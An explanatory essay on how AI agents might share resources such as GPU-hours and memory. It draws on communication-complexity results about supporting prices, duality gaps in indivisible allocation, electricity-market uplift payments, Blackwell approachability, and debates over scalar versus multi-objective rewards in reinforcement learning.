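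The word "continuous" in the theorem is meant to block a trick that packs any two numbers into one by alternating their digits. Packed this way, 0.50 and 0.00 become 0.5000, while 0.49 and 0.99 become 0.4999, so a change of 0.0001 in the packed number moves the second price from 0 to almost 1. Requiring messages to change smoothly with the agents' circumstances rules this out, though Marschak notes that plain continuity doesn't stop every such trick. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, instead measure the distance between two messages by how different the situations they describe are. In software, a packed number needs as many digits as the separate numbers together, so a "single number" with two prices packed into its digits is a vector-valued scheme.

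### Every protocol that finds the best allocation reveals prices

These theorems do not cover a machine that cannot be divided between agents. They also leave open whether agents could find the best allocation without prices by exchanging messages more cleverly. Segal's smallest example suggests not. Two agents want the same object, such as an hour on a GPU, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values would take four bits, but two are enough. Agent 1 says whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and agent 2 then decides who gets the hour. If agent 1 says "low", agent 2 takes the hour unless its own value is 0. If agent 1 says "high", agent 2 takes the hour only if its own value is 3.

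| Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 gives the hour to | Agent 2's value must be | Supporting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | agent 1 | 0 | 0 |
| low | agent 2 | 1 or more | 1 |
| high | agent 1 | 2 or less | 2 |
| high | agent 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the four possible conversations reveals a price, even though neither agent mentions one. In the second row, agent 1 values the hour at 1 or less and agent 2 values it at 1 or more, so at a price of 1, agent 2 is content to buy it and agent 1 is content not to.

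Nisan and Segal proved that this happens in every protocol that always finds an allocation with the highest total value. In their model, each agent knows only its own value for each possible allocation, and the agents can talk in any order for any number of rounds. To find the least they must reveal, Nisan and Segal imagine an oracle that knows every agent's values and writes out the whole conversation in advance. Each agent accepts the script if its own lines are what it would have said, given its values. An oracle can imitate any real conversation, so the agents must communicate at least as much as the oracle would have to announce.

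The proof depends on the fact that each agent checks the script against its own values only. Suppose a script fits when agent 1 has values *a* and agent 2 has values *b*, and also fits when they have *a*′ and *b*′. Then it must also fit *a* with *b*′ and *a*′ with *b*. The chosen allocation *x* has to be the best one in all four cases. Now define a price for agent *i* to move from *x* to any other allocation *y*:

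*p*ᵢ(*y*) = the largest value of *v*ᵢ(*y*) − *v*ᵢ(*x*) that fits the conversation

This is the most that agent *i* could gain from the move, so at this price the agent has no reason to want it. The prices of *y*, added over all agents, cannot exceed zero. If they did, some combination of values consistent with the conversation would make *y* better than *x* in total, and the protocol's choice of *x* would be wrong. Since the price of *x* is zero for every agent, a seller who charged these prices could not earn more from any other allocation. Anyone who knows the protocol and has followed the conversation can calculate the prices.

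The theorem assumes that agents tell the truth, so prices do more than keep traders honest. But it doesn't require agents to bid or quote prices to each other. Segal reports a problem in which agents can find the best allocation through ordinary conversation, using a number of bits proportional to the number of items, while any method that only quotes prices and asks what agents would buy needs exponentially many questions. The theorem also covers only protocols that find the best allocation every time. Segal shows that a protocol that only has to find it with high probability can sometimes do so with little or no communication, and without revealing supporting prices.

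### The price list for bundles

Shop prices are the same for every customer and add up item by item. The prices in Nisan and Segal's theorem need not do either. Suppose agent 1 needs a GPU slot and a memory block together, which are worth 4 to it as a pair and nothing separately. Agent 2 can use either one, also for a value of 4, and gains nothing from the second. Every way of handing out the two items then has a total value of 4. With the price of receiving nothing set at zero, only one set of prices supports any of these allocations:

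| | GPU slot | Memory block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pays | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent 2 pays | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Agent 1 can get either item alone for free but pays 4 for both together, while the other agent pays 4 for the slot alone. No pair of ordinary item prices would work here.

Agent 2's values in this example come from a general recipe. Whatever agent 1's values *v* are, give agent 2 the value

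*v*(all items) − *v*(all items except those in *S*)

for each bundle *S*. Every split between the two agents then has the same total value, and the supporting prices for agent 1 must equal its own values exactly. Since agent 1 might have had any values, the protocol must be able to announce any such price list, with one entry for every bundle. With *L* items there are 2^*L* − 1 bundles, or 1,073,741,823 for 30 items. In the worst case, finding the best allocation therefore takes at least as much communication as revealing all of one agent's preferences.

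Settling for less than the best allocation helps only in some cases. Nisan and Segal work out several:

| Agents' values | To find the best allocation | To get close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, two agents | at least 2^*L* − 1 numbers | exponentially many bits to guarantee more than half the best value |
| Each extra item adds no more than it would to a smaller bundle | exponentially many numbers | *N* × *L* numbers guarantee half the best value |
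| Items are substitutes | *L* prices | a number of bits that grows polynomially |
| Items are identical | at least *L* numbers | about log *L* bits for any fixed error |

For two agents with unrestricted values, auctioning everything as one lot guarantees half the best value, so the first row shows that any better guarantee is impractical for large *L*. Items are substitutes when a rise in the price of one never makes an agent want less of another. This strict condition fails for a GPU slot and a memory block that a task needs together.

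When items are identical, agents can communicate much less by approximating their values. If values are scaled so that no agent values the whole stock at more than 1, and each agent rounds its values to tenths, it only has to report the quantities, at most ten, at which its rounded value goes up. With about a million identical GPU-hours, each quantity takes 20 bits, so an agent sends at most 200 bits instead of a million numbers. The resulting allocation falls short of the best total value by at most 0.1 per agent.

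Nisan and Segal therefore support Hayek's argument that finding the best allocation requires prices, but weaken his argument that prices reduce how much agents must communicate, since the prices can contain as much information as everything the agents know. A short price list requires favourable conditions, such as divisible resources with no increasing returns, or items that are substitutes. The owners of A and B tasks need only two prices, although every task uses both resources, because they can run fractions of a task. Agents that compete for whole machines, or for exclusive use of several tools at once, may need a longer list.

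### From prices to a plan

Even when a short price list exists, someone still has to find it. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) compares agents that each send one report to a centre with agents that respond to one another over several rounds. In the paper's simplest setting, each of *n* agents wants one of *n* items and has a private list of acceptable ones. An agent that can send only a short report doesn't know which of its acceptable items the others want, so it can't tell which ones to report.

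If each of *n* agents names one acceptable item at random, the guarantee is roughly one match for every √*n* in the best possible matching. For 10,000 agents, that is about one in a hundred, ignoring constant factors. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that other one-shot schemes with short reports can't do much better. When agents can communicate over several rounds, each item starts at a price of zero. In each round, every unmatched agent sends only the name of one item, chosen at random from those that suit it best at current prices. Each named item goes to one of the agents that named it, and its price rises slightly. On average, the result comes within any fixed percentage of the best matching after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

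The same contrast appears with bundles. When items are substitutes, finding the best allocation takes exponential communication if agents report only once, but polynomial communication if they can interact. The information a scheme gathers therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as the size of each message, and a series of very short bids can be more useful than one long sealed bid.

Even when the right prices are known, ties can spoil the result. The owners of A and B tasks, for example, couldn't tell from the prices how many tasks to run. In *Coordination Complexity*, Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2018) study a coordinator that knows the whole problem and broadcasts one message to everybody. To avoid ties, the coordinator announces prices for a slightly altered problem in which every agent has a single best choice.

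In the running example, suppose each owner agrees to subtract a penalty of 0.005 times the square of its number of tasks when it calculates its surplus. The coordinator then announces prices of 0.6 for a GPU-hour and 0.1 for a unit of memory. An A task costs 3 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves 0.1 per task, so the owner of A maximises 0.1*a* − 0.005*a*² by running exactly ten tasks. A B task costs 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, which also leaves 0.1, so the owner of B runs ten as well. With the shared rule, the coordinator can announce two prices instead of sending each owner separate instructions. In other problems the penalty moves the plan slightly away from the best one, and the coordinator has to weigh that loss against the length of the message.

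Cummings and colleagues show that a broadcast of about *k* log(*nk*) bits can coordinate *n* agents that each want one of *k* kinds of goods. With 10,000 agents and four kinds, that is roughly 60 bits, ignoring constant factors, while telling each agent separately which kind to take would need 20,000. If supplies are large, the resulting allocation is close to the best possible. They also prove that to guarantee any fixed share of the best result, a broadcast must grow at least in proportion to *k*. This nearly answers the question about single-value signals, because a signal of fixed length can't keep that guarantee as the number of kinds grows, however the coordinator chooses it.

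The short broadcast works only if somebody already knows the whole problem, the agents follow the rule, and the total value and the use of each shared resource are sums of separate contributions from each agent. Cummings and colleagues cite work by Deng, Papadimitriou and Safra on a problem without this additive structure, where the message has to grow with the number of buyers.

Information that keeps agents honest may not help coordinate them. *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) considers a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know how much they value quality. Suppose the sellers offer fast or slow GPUs and the buyers have urgent or ordinary jobs. Before anyone reports, an independent source announces whether the total number of fast sellers and urgent buyers is odd or even. If one participant lies, the reports no longer match the announcement and the market cancels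 all trades, so the liar gains nothing. One bit is enough for a market of any size. With more types, the number of possible announcements need only equal the number of seller types or buyer types, whichever is larger. The check can miss two lies that cancel out, and it detects no lies if the market computes the announcement from the reports themselves.

Vaccari then shows that buyers with far more information than this can still end up competing for the same seller. Two identical sellers face three buyers, and everybody knows that exactly two of the buyers have urgent jobs, but an urgent buyer can't tell which of the others is also urgent. Any fixed plan sends at least two of the three buyers to the same seller, and those two may be the urgent ones. If urgent buyers pick a seller at random, they pick the same one half the time. Vaccari solves this with a clearing rule that uses all the applications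 to assign buyers to sellers.

### Whether cheap bandwidth removes the problem

AI agents can exchange far more data than the traders Hayek had in mind, so perhaps they could tell each other everything instead of compressing it. This is largely true for divisible resources, even when there are many of them. With *N* = 10,000 agents and *L* = 1,000 goods, the formula *N*(*L* − 1) gives just under 10 million numbers, or about 80 megabytes at eight bytes each, which is too little data to justify merging the thousand resources into one unit.

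Nisan and Segal calculate that, for two agents with unrestricted values for bundles drawn from 40 items, guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as one lot requires about 16 gigabytes of communication. A data centre can move that much in seconds, but each further item roughly doubles the amount. By the same formula, 50 items require about 16 terabytes and 60 items about 15 petabytes. If a token carries 18 bits, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem could carry at most about 2.3 trillion bits, enough for 44 items but not for 46.

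A better version of the objection is that these limits allow for every conceivable set of values, while real agents may have values that are easy to describe. The owner of A tasks could say that each task needs (3, 1) and is worth 2, which determines its value for every bundle. If a short program can compute each agent's values, the agents can send their programs to a centre, which computes the allocation. Nisan and Segal themselves urge auction designers to look for restricted classes of values like these. The computation can still be hard, but they report that by 2006 solvers could find exact answers for hundreds of items.

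This reply works well for agents that run on explicit code, but a language model that has to reason through each bundle to value it has no explicit valuation program to send. Segal treats the effort of working out one's own preferences separately from communication, and a faster network doesn't reduce that effort.

Models also perform worse when their input gets very long. *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?*, by He, Narayan and colleagues, describes a common arrangement, used partly for this reason, in which smaller models read long documents and pass summaries to a larger model. In their tests, enlarging the summarising model from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 12%. The larger summarisers also wrote up to 4.6 times more concisely. The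 tests used older models such as GPT-4o and involved answering questions, not dividing resources, but they suggest that agents with plenty of bandwidth can still benefit from good compression. A summary can keep many quantities separate, so these results don't support reducing everything to one number.

Sending more data also doesn't make agents report truthfully. Suppose agent 1 announces its value for the GPU-hour and agent 2 then decides who gets it. The announced value is a supporting price, but if agent 1 has to pay that price, it will want to understate its value. If its true value is 3 and agent 2's is 0, it can announce 1, still get the GPU-hour, and save 2. Nisan and Segal describe a remedy in which each agent receives a payment equal to the value that all the others get. Every agent then gains most when the total value is highest. To recover the money, the designer can charge each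 agent the total value that the others could have reached without it. Finding those totals requires solving the problem again with each agent left out, which multiplies the communication by at most *N* + 1.

Telling an agent the goal can give it a reason to lie. Segal describes an expert who knows how to achieve various goals and a manager who knows which goal matters. If the manager states the goal first, they can communicate briefly, but the expert can then slant its advice towards the outcome it prefers. If the manager keeps the goal secret, the expert has no reason to lie, but it must report almost everything it knows, which can take exponentially more communication.

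## Optimisation theory: good allocations that no price or weighted sum selects

Even if every agent reports truthfully and communication is unlimited, so that a designer knows every outcome the system can achieve, the designer still has to pick one. The usual tools are a weighted sum of the agents' results or a set of prices. The shape of the set of achievable outcomes determines whether these tools can reach every good one.

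### Outcomes that no weights select

Each outcome is a point on a graph with one axis for each agent or objective. The set of achievable outcomes is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Every Pareto-efficient point of a convex set maximises some weighted sum in which no weight is negative. This is because the points that are better than an efficient point on every axis form a convex region containing no achievable outcomes, and a straight line (or a plane, with three axes) can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. The slope of that line gives the weights.

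The set of possible outcomes for the owners of A and B tasks is convex because they can run fractions of a task. With the A owner's result written first, the efficient edge consists of two straight segments, one from (26⅔, 0) to (20, 10) and one from (20, 10) to (0, 13⅓). Running ten tasks of each kind yields (20, 10), which has the highest weighted sum whenever A's weight is between 1/6 and 3/2 of B's. The egalitarian plan, which gives each owner about 11.4, lies on the second segment. It has the highest sum only if A's weight is exactly 1/6 of B's, and then every plan on that segment ties with it. Weights can therefore leave the same kind of tie as prices.

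When allocations can't be fractional, a weighted sum can miss an efficient outcome whatever the weights. Suppose the only three possible plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. All three are efficient, because switching from one to another improves one score only by lowering the other. With weight *w* on the first objective and 1 − *w* on the second, the weighted sums are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4). *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for neural networks trained on several objectives. Where the curve of efficient outcomes bends inwards, a weighted sum finds only its two ends.

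The egalitarian rule compares the plans by their worse results, which are 0, 0 and 4, so it picks (4, 4). This rule also gives each plan a single number, so the weighted sum misses (4, 4) because it adds the results, not because it gives each plan a single number. A more general version, Tchebycheff scalarisation, multiplies each result's shortfall from the best possible value by a weight and picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best possible value here is 10 for both objectives, so (4, 4) has shortfalls of 6 and 6. The method picks (4, 4) whenever the first objective has between 37.5% and 62.5% of the weight. By varying the weights, a designer can reach every efficient outcome, whatever the shape of the edge.

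Worst-score rules also have drawbacks. They give (4, 4) and (4, 7) the same score, so they need a second rule to break ties. Chen and colleagues add that the kinks in such a score slow training, so halving the error can take about four times as many steps. Worst-score rules are also harder to delegate. Under a weighted sum, an agent that knows the weights can calculate what its own action adds to the total. Under a worst-score rule, a gain counts only if it raises the objective that is currently worst, so the agent also needs information about the state of the whole system.

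### A capacity that no price fills

Prices can fail in a similar way. A system has 10 units of one resource and three agents, each of which needs its full amount or gets nothing from it:

| Agent | Units needed | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

The best plan serves B and C, for a total of 13. No price supports this plan, because C will buy only at 1.2 per unit or less, and at that price A wants to buy too, which brings demand to 16.

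Prices still give an upper limit on what any plan can achieve. At price *p*, a plan can't be worth more than what the whole capacity would fetch plus the most that each agent could gain by buying:

bound = 10*p* + max(0, 9 − 6*p*) + max(0, 7 − 5*p*) + max(0, 6 − 5*p*)

The lowest value of this bound is 14.6, at a price of 1.4. The system could earn the same amount if B could run four-fifths of its task for four-fifths of the value. The duality gap is the difference between 14.6 and 13, or 1.6. Hübner (2025) proves in *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* that supporting prices exist if and only if this gap is zero.

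The gap also measures how much it would cost to make everyone content. At a price of 1.4, A misses a gain of 0.6, and C pays 7 for something worth 6. Payments of 0.6 to A and 1 to C, totalling 1.6, would settle both complaints. Hübner shows that no other price or plan can bring this total below the gap.

Now add more copies of each agent and increase the capacity in proportion:

| Copies of each agent | Capacity | Best plan | Price-based bound | Gap |
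|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 29.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 41 | 43.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 40 | 57 | 58.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 73 | 73 | 0 |

With five copies, the best plan serves all five A agents and four of the B agents, and a price of 1.4 supports it. At that price, the A agents want to buy, the C agents don't, and the B agents are indifferent, so a queue or some other rule has to determine which four B agents buy.

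Adding five copies raises the bound by 73 and the value of the best plan by at least 73, so the gap is at most 3.2 for any number of copies. With about 5,000 copies, the total value is about 73,000, and a gap of 3.2 would be less than 0.005% of it.

### Why the gap doesn't grow with the number of agents

Suppose a plan that allows part shares gives them to two agents when there is only one resource. The designer can move units from one agent to the other, in whichever direction doesn't lower the total value, until one of them has either everything it needs or nothing, which leaves at most one agent with a part share. With *m* resources, the moves must keep the total use of each resource unchanged, which is possible as long as more than *m* agents have part shares. So at most *m* agents end up with a part share, however many agents the system has.

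This is an application of the Shapley–Folkman theorem, which *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) states for sets of any shape. Take several sets of points in *d* dimensions, fill in each one to make it convex, and add them together. Any point in the sum can be built from original points of all but at most *d* of the sets. Jean-Pierre Aubin and Ivar Ekeland used the theorem in 1976 to bound the duality gap. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, tightened their result to

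gap ≤ *ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρ*ₘ

where *m* is the largest number of shared limits that can bind at the same time. Each *ρ* is the most by which part shares can overstate one agent's value, and the sum takes the agents with the largest *ρ* first. For an all-or-nothing task, *ρ* is no more than the value of the task. The bound in the three-agent example is therefore 9, for any number of copies.

Prices therefore work well when thousands of agents share a few resources. If the best plan runs 10,000 equally valuable tasks on four shared resources, the gap is at most the value of four tasks, or 0.04% of the plan's total value. One price for each resource then determines nearly all of the allocation, and a scheduler has to handle only a few agents individually.

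However, knowing that a near-best plan exists isn't enough to find it. In an example like one Udell and Boyd give, ten tasks each need a whole GPU-hour, but only 9.5 GPU-hours are available. If part shares counted, every way of using up the capacity would be worth 9.5 tasks. But sharing the time equally gives each task 0.95 of an hour and finishes none of them, while giving nine tasks a full hour finishes nine. To avoid plans like the equal split, Udell and Boyd use randomly chosen weights to break ties among the solutions that are equally good when part shares count. This almost surely leads to a solution with few part shares.

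### When the gap matters

A system with a few large agents can lose a lot, because one task may be worth a large part of the total. Agents that are useful only together cause the same problem, since a team of 50 that must all run or all wait behaves like one large agent.

The number of shared limits can also grow with the system. A task usually has to fit on one server, so a cluster of 250 servers with two resources each has 500 limits rather than two. *CvxCluster* (Nnorom, Boyd and Levis, 2026) tests a scheduler that pools servers of the same type, computes shadow prices for their resources, and then places tasks in order of priority minus resource cost. With 1,000 tasks on 25 servers, the total priority of the placed tasks was 0.7% below the optimum. With 10,000 tasks on 250 servers, it was 1.8% below, although the scheduler was 586 times as fast as the exact solver. Some of this loss comes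 from the simple placement step rather than the prices, but the loss did not disappear when the number of tasks grew tenfold.

The exact solver did better partly by leaving out a few large, important tasks to make room for many small, unimportant ones. The best plan in the three-agent example also leaves out A, which has the highest value per unit. An operator might reasonably accept the small loss to get a schedule that follows priorities.

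Small stocks are another difficulty. *Approximately Envy-Free Spectrum Allocation with Complementarities* (Tang and Subramanian, 2016) studies agents that each want at most *k* items in total. Its method chooses an allocation by lottery and sets prices that approximately support it, but may hand out up to *k* − 1 more units of each good than exist. If no agent wants more than four items, an operator can cover the excess by holding back three units of each good. Holding back three GPUs out of 1,000 leaves little of the stock idle, but holding back three out of four would leave most of it idle. The bundle prices from communication theory avoid this over-allocation, but may need a separate price for every combination of items.

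More resources also make it less likely that supporting prices exist. Hübner considers *n* agents drawn from the same distribution, of which *c* are flexible (they accept part shares). With *m* resources, the chance that supporting prices exist is at least the number of ways to choose *m* flexible agents divided by the number of ways to choose any *m* agents. If 45 of 50 agents are flexible, this lower bound is 90% for one resource, 65% for four and 3% for 24. Merging resources into a common unit doesn't help, because each resource is still limited whether or not it has its own price.

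### Side payments in electricity markets

Power stations are an example of indivisible commitments. Many have start-up costs and a minimum output, so they can't run at a tenth of their capacity. Stevens, Cramton and Toniotti (2026), in *Does Financial Trading Smooth Non-Convex Markets?*, give an example in which a station offers 100 megawatt-hours at $30 each, all or nothing. One buyer needs 90 and will pay well over $30. Another will take the remaining 10, but only at $20 or less. The best plan runs the station and serves both buyers, but no single price supports this plan, because the station loses money below $30 and the second buyer won't pay more than $20. The market operator can set the price at $20 and pay the station another $1,000 to cover its loss.

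PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States, makes such side payments, known as uplift. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts them at $269.8 million in 2024 and $764.8 million in 2025. These were 0.6% and 1.1% of the total cost of wholesale power, according to a separate presentation by Monitoring Analytics (2026). *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* reports uplift charges of $979.8 million in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

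Uplift payments are small relative to the whole market, but Stevens and colleagues list several drawbacks. The payments treat participants differently, are hard for outsiders to follow, can encourage gaming, and hide costs that a price would reveal to investors. One response is convex hull pricing, which sets the uniform price that minimises total uplift, as *Copositive Characterizations of Convex Hull Pricing* (2026) explains. In the three-agent example, that price is 1.4.

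Flexible participants also help. PJM's financial traders, who bet on the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices, place bids that the market can accept in part. In 2020 PJM introduced a fee on these trades, and trading volume fell sharply. Stevens and colleagues find that real-time side payments then rose by 80%. The pandemic disrupted electricity demand in the same year, so the fee may not explain all of the increase.

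Hübner's data from European auctions show the same pattern. Over 281 days in 2023, supporting prices existed on 99% of days in Poland, where nearly all the bid volume was flexible, but on only 5% of days in Great Britain, where about 64% was. The size of the inflexible bids matters as well as their number. Based on the number of bids alone, Hübner's formula would give Germany at least a 65% chance of supporting prices on a given day, but they existed on only 13% of days because the inflexible bids were much larger than the others. Even so, Germany's gap was at most about €840 on half of the days, in an auction that typically created about €2.5 billion in value.

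A company that runs all its own agents can tell agent A to wait. Agents that work for different users may need side payments, which give them a reason to exaggerate what they are giving up.

### One price that moves over time

So far each price has stayed fixed while the agents decide. A scheduler can also adjust it after every round:

new price = old price + step × (units requested − capacity)

with zero as the lowest price allowed. Suppose agents A, B and C each bring a new task every round, the capacity is 10 units a round, and the step is 0.01. Start the price at 1.365. A and B buy, demand is 11, and the price rises by 0.01. The same happens in the next three rounds. In the fifth round the price is 1.405, so only A buys. Demand falls to 6, the price drops back to 1.365, and the cycle starts again.

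Over the five rounds, the agents request exactly 50 units for tasks worth 73. Repeating the best single-round plan five times would give only 65. Five rounds with one copy of each agent thus achieve the same total as one round with five copies. But demand exceeds capacity by one unit in each of the first four rounds, so some of the work has to wait until the fifth. Such delays are possible under a daily token budget but not under a memory limit, because spare memory later doesn't help a server that runs out now.

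With several resources, the scheduler updates each price the same way, using only the demand for that resource. *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025) uses iterative methods of this family to compute electricity prices.

### Changing weights and several targets

Weights can change over time in the same way. Suppose the plans (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) are available in every round, and the target is an average of 5 on both objectives. The scheduler puts all the weight on whichever objective is behind its target, and picks (10, 0) if neither is, so it alternates between (10, 0) and (0, 10). After an even number of rounds both averages are exactly 5, and after 99 rounds the lower one is about 4.95. The scheduler compares the plans by a single number in every round, yet its averages on both objectives are higher than those from always choosing (4, 4).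 If each round serves different users who need at least 4 on both objectives, a good average does not help them, and a worst-score rule is the better choice.

In this example the scheduler knows what each plan will deliver. In 1956 David Blackwell asked what a player can guarantee when the results also depend on an opponent. A target set is approachable if the player can bring its average result as close to the set as it likes, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that a closed convex set is approachable if and only if the player could reach it in a single round whenever it knew the opponent's strategy in advance.

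For example, suppose a scheduler must reserve a share *x* of a cluster for urgent tasks before the share *y* they need is known, and the goal is for the two to match. No fixed *x* matches every *y*. But if *y* were known first, the scheduler could set *x* = *y*, so by the theorem it can make the averages match over many rounds even when *y* is not known in advance. One way is to reserve the share that urgent tasks needed in the previous round. After *T* rounds, the average reserved share and the average needed share differ by at most 1/*T*.

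Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, connect this problem to one that involves only a single number. In no-regret learning, an algorithm makes a choice in each round and then learns what it cost. Its regret is the difference between its total cost and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round shrinking towards zero, even if an opponent sets the costs. Abernethy and colleagues show how to use any such algorithm to pursue several targets:

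1. The algorithm proposes a weight for each target.
2. The player combines the targets into one weighted score and chooses an action that keeps the weighted violation at zero or below, whatever the opponent does.
3. The player observes the result for each target separately and reports it to the algorithm, which adjusts the weights.

Because of the second step, the weighted violations add up to zero or less over all rounds. No regret means that no fixed set of weights would have given a much larger total. So the player can't keep missing one target, because a fixed weight on that target would then have given a much larger total. The average distance from the target set is therefore at most the regret divided by the number of rounds. When regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for standard algorithms, 100 times as many rounds cut this bound to a tenth. Abernethy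 and colleagues also prove the converse, that any method for approachability yields a no-regret algorithm. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines whether such conversions also preserve the speed of convergence.

So one number is enough for each decision, but someone has to keep a separate record for each target, as with a price vector. A weighted total alone would not show which target the scheduler had missed or which weight to raise.

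Developers also change weights while training a neural network. Dynamic Weight Average, a method Chen and colleagues describe, gives the most weight to the objective that is improving most slowly. If the error has just fallen by 10% on one task and by half on another, the weights at the standard setting become about 1.1 and 0.9. Training produces a final network rather than an average of the networks along the way, so Blackwell's guarantee about averages doesn't apply to it. Whether changing the weights helps has to be tested by experiment.

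## Experiments with learning agents given one reward or several

Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many attempts it learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In the multi-objective version, the reward is a list with one number for each objective, and the agent's total for a run is

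**v** = **R**₀ + *γ***R**₁ + *γ*²**R**₂ + …

where **R**ₜ is the list it receives at step *t*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two such totals can't always be ranked, so many methods add a utility function *u* that turns **v** into one number. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if the developer knows *u* in advance, the agent can learn one way of acting. If *u* is unknown or may change, the agent can learn a set of good trade-offs and leave the choice for later.

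### Can one reward express every goal?

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), arguing that reward maximisation could account for intelligence in general. They accepted that agents often have several objectives, but thought a single reward could represent a weighted combination of them.

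Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums miss some efficient trade-offs and that no single number can represent strict priorities. Their most practical objection is that an agent trained only on a combined reward is slower to adapt when its goals change. Suppose a scheduler has learned from a total that weights speed and energy use equally, and then the price of electricity doubles. It can't tell which of its past actions saved energy, whereas a scheduler that learned about speed and energy separately can adapt almost at once.

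*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. It proves that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal *γ*-indifference. Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B also to prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and the worst of three options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Under temporal *γ*-indifference, putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor that depends on the step, but may not reverse it. The theorem also has a formal version in Lean,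 a language for computer-checked proofs.

Several ordinary-sounding goals break at least one axiom:

| Goal | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| Leave some pairs of outcomes unranked | Completeness |
| Put safety strictly before speed | Continuity |
| Finish as many tasks as possible within a limit on average memory use | Independence and continuity |
| Earn a high total, with a penalty for variance | Temporal *γ*-indifference |
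| Take different actions in two situations, either way round | Temporal *γ*-indifference |

The last two are the easiest to repair, because the designer can let the reward depend on what happened earlier. If the first four axioms hold, a single reward that can depend on the whole history is always enough.

The memory limit is harder to express. Suppose plan A finishes 5 tasks with 10 units of memory, plan B finishes 8 with 12 units, and plan C finishes 2 with 4 units. With an average limit of 10 units, the scheduler prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Choosing between B and C by coin toss finishes 5 tasks on average with 8 units, while a toss between A and C finishes 3.5 with 7 units. Both tosses respect the limit, so the scheduler prefers the one with B, which violates independence. It does best by choosing B three times out of four and C otherwise, which finishes 6.5 tasks on average.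 A reward that subtracts 0.75 tasks per unit of memory makes B and C tie and puts both ahead of A, but as with the shadow prices for GPU-hours and memory, the tie does not determine how often to choose each.

So neither side of the 2021 dispute was right about all goals. The theorem doesn't show whether an agent can learn to pursue a goal that a single reward can express, or what the agent gains in practice from a list of rewards, and later work has mostly addressed those questions.

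### Two small games and three ways to learn them

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested three learning algorithms on two standard games. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine heads for one of ten treasures. The more distant treasures are worth more, but every step loses the submarine one point, so the shortest route to each treasure is a separate efficient solution. In Four-Room, the agent collects three kinds of objects on its way to a goal, and each kind is an objective. Nobody knows the full set of efficient solutions to this game.

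All three algorithms receive the full list of rewards. They are forms of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. The first two keep a separate estimate for each objective and combine the estimates only to choose an action. One uses a weighted sum, and the other uses Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff) scalarisation, which is based on the largest weighted shortfall. Shah and Jeewa trained both algorithms separately for each set of weights, with 11 sets in Deep Sea Treasure and 64 in Four-Room. The third algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and learns many trade-offs in a single run.

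The results for Deep Sea Treasure are averages over ten trials:

| | Solutions found | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Distance from the true solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 343.79 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 259.81 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 10.02 | 0.137 |
| All efficient solutions | 10 | 801.84 | 8.76 | 0 |

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the solutions match or beat, measured from a very bad reference point. By hypervolume, the three algorithms look almost equally good, though one found nine solutions and another only two. This is because the solution that reaches the largest treasure, with a discounted value of 18.61 and a time cost of 8.64, accounts for most of the hypervolume. With the reference point at a value of 0 and a cost of 50, it alone covers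 18.61 × 41.36, or about 770, which is 96% of the maximum. In *MOMAland*, Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) warn that compressing a set of solutions into any one number introduces bias, and they recommend using several measures.

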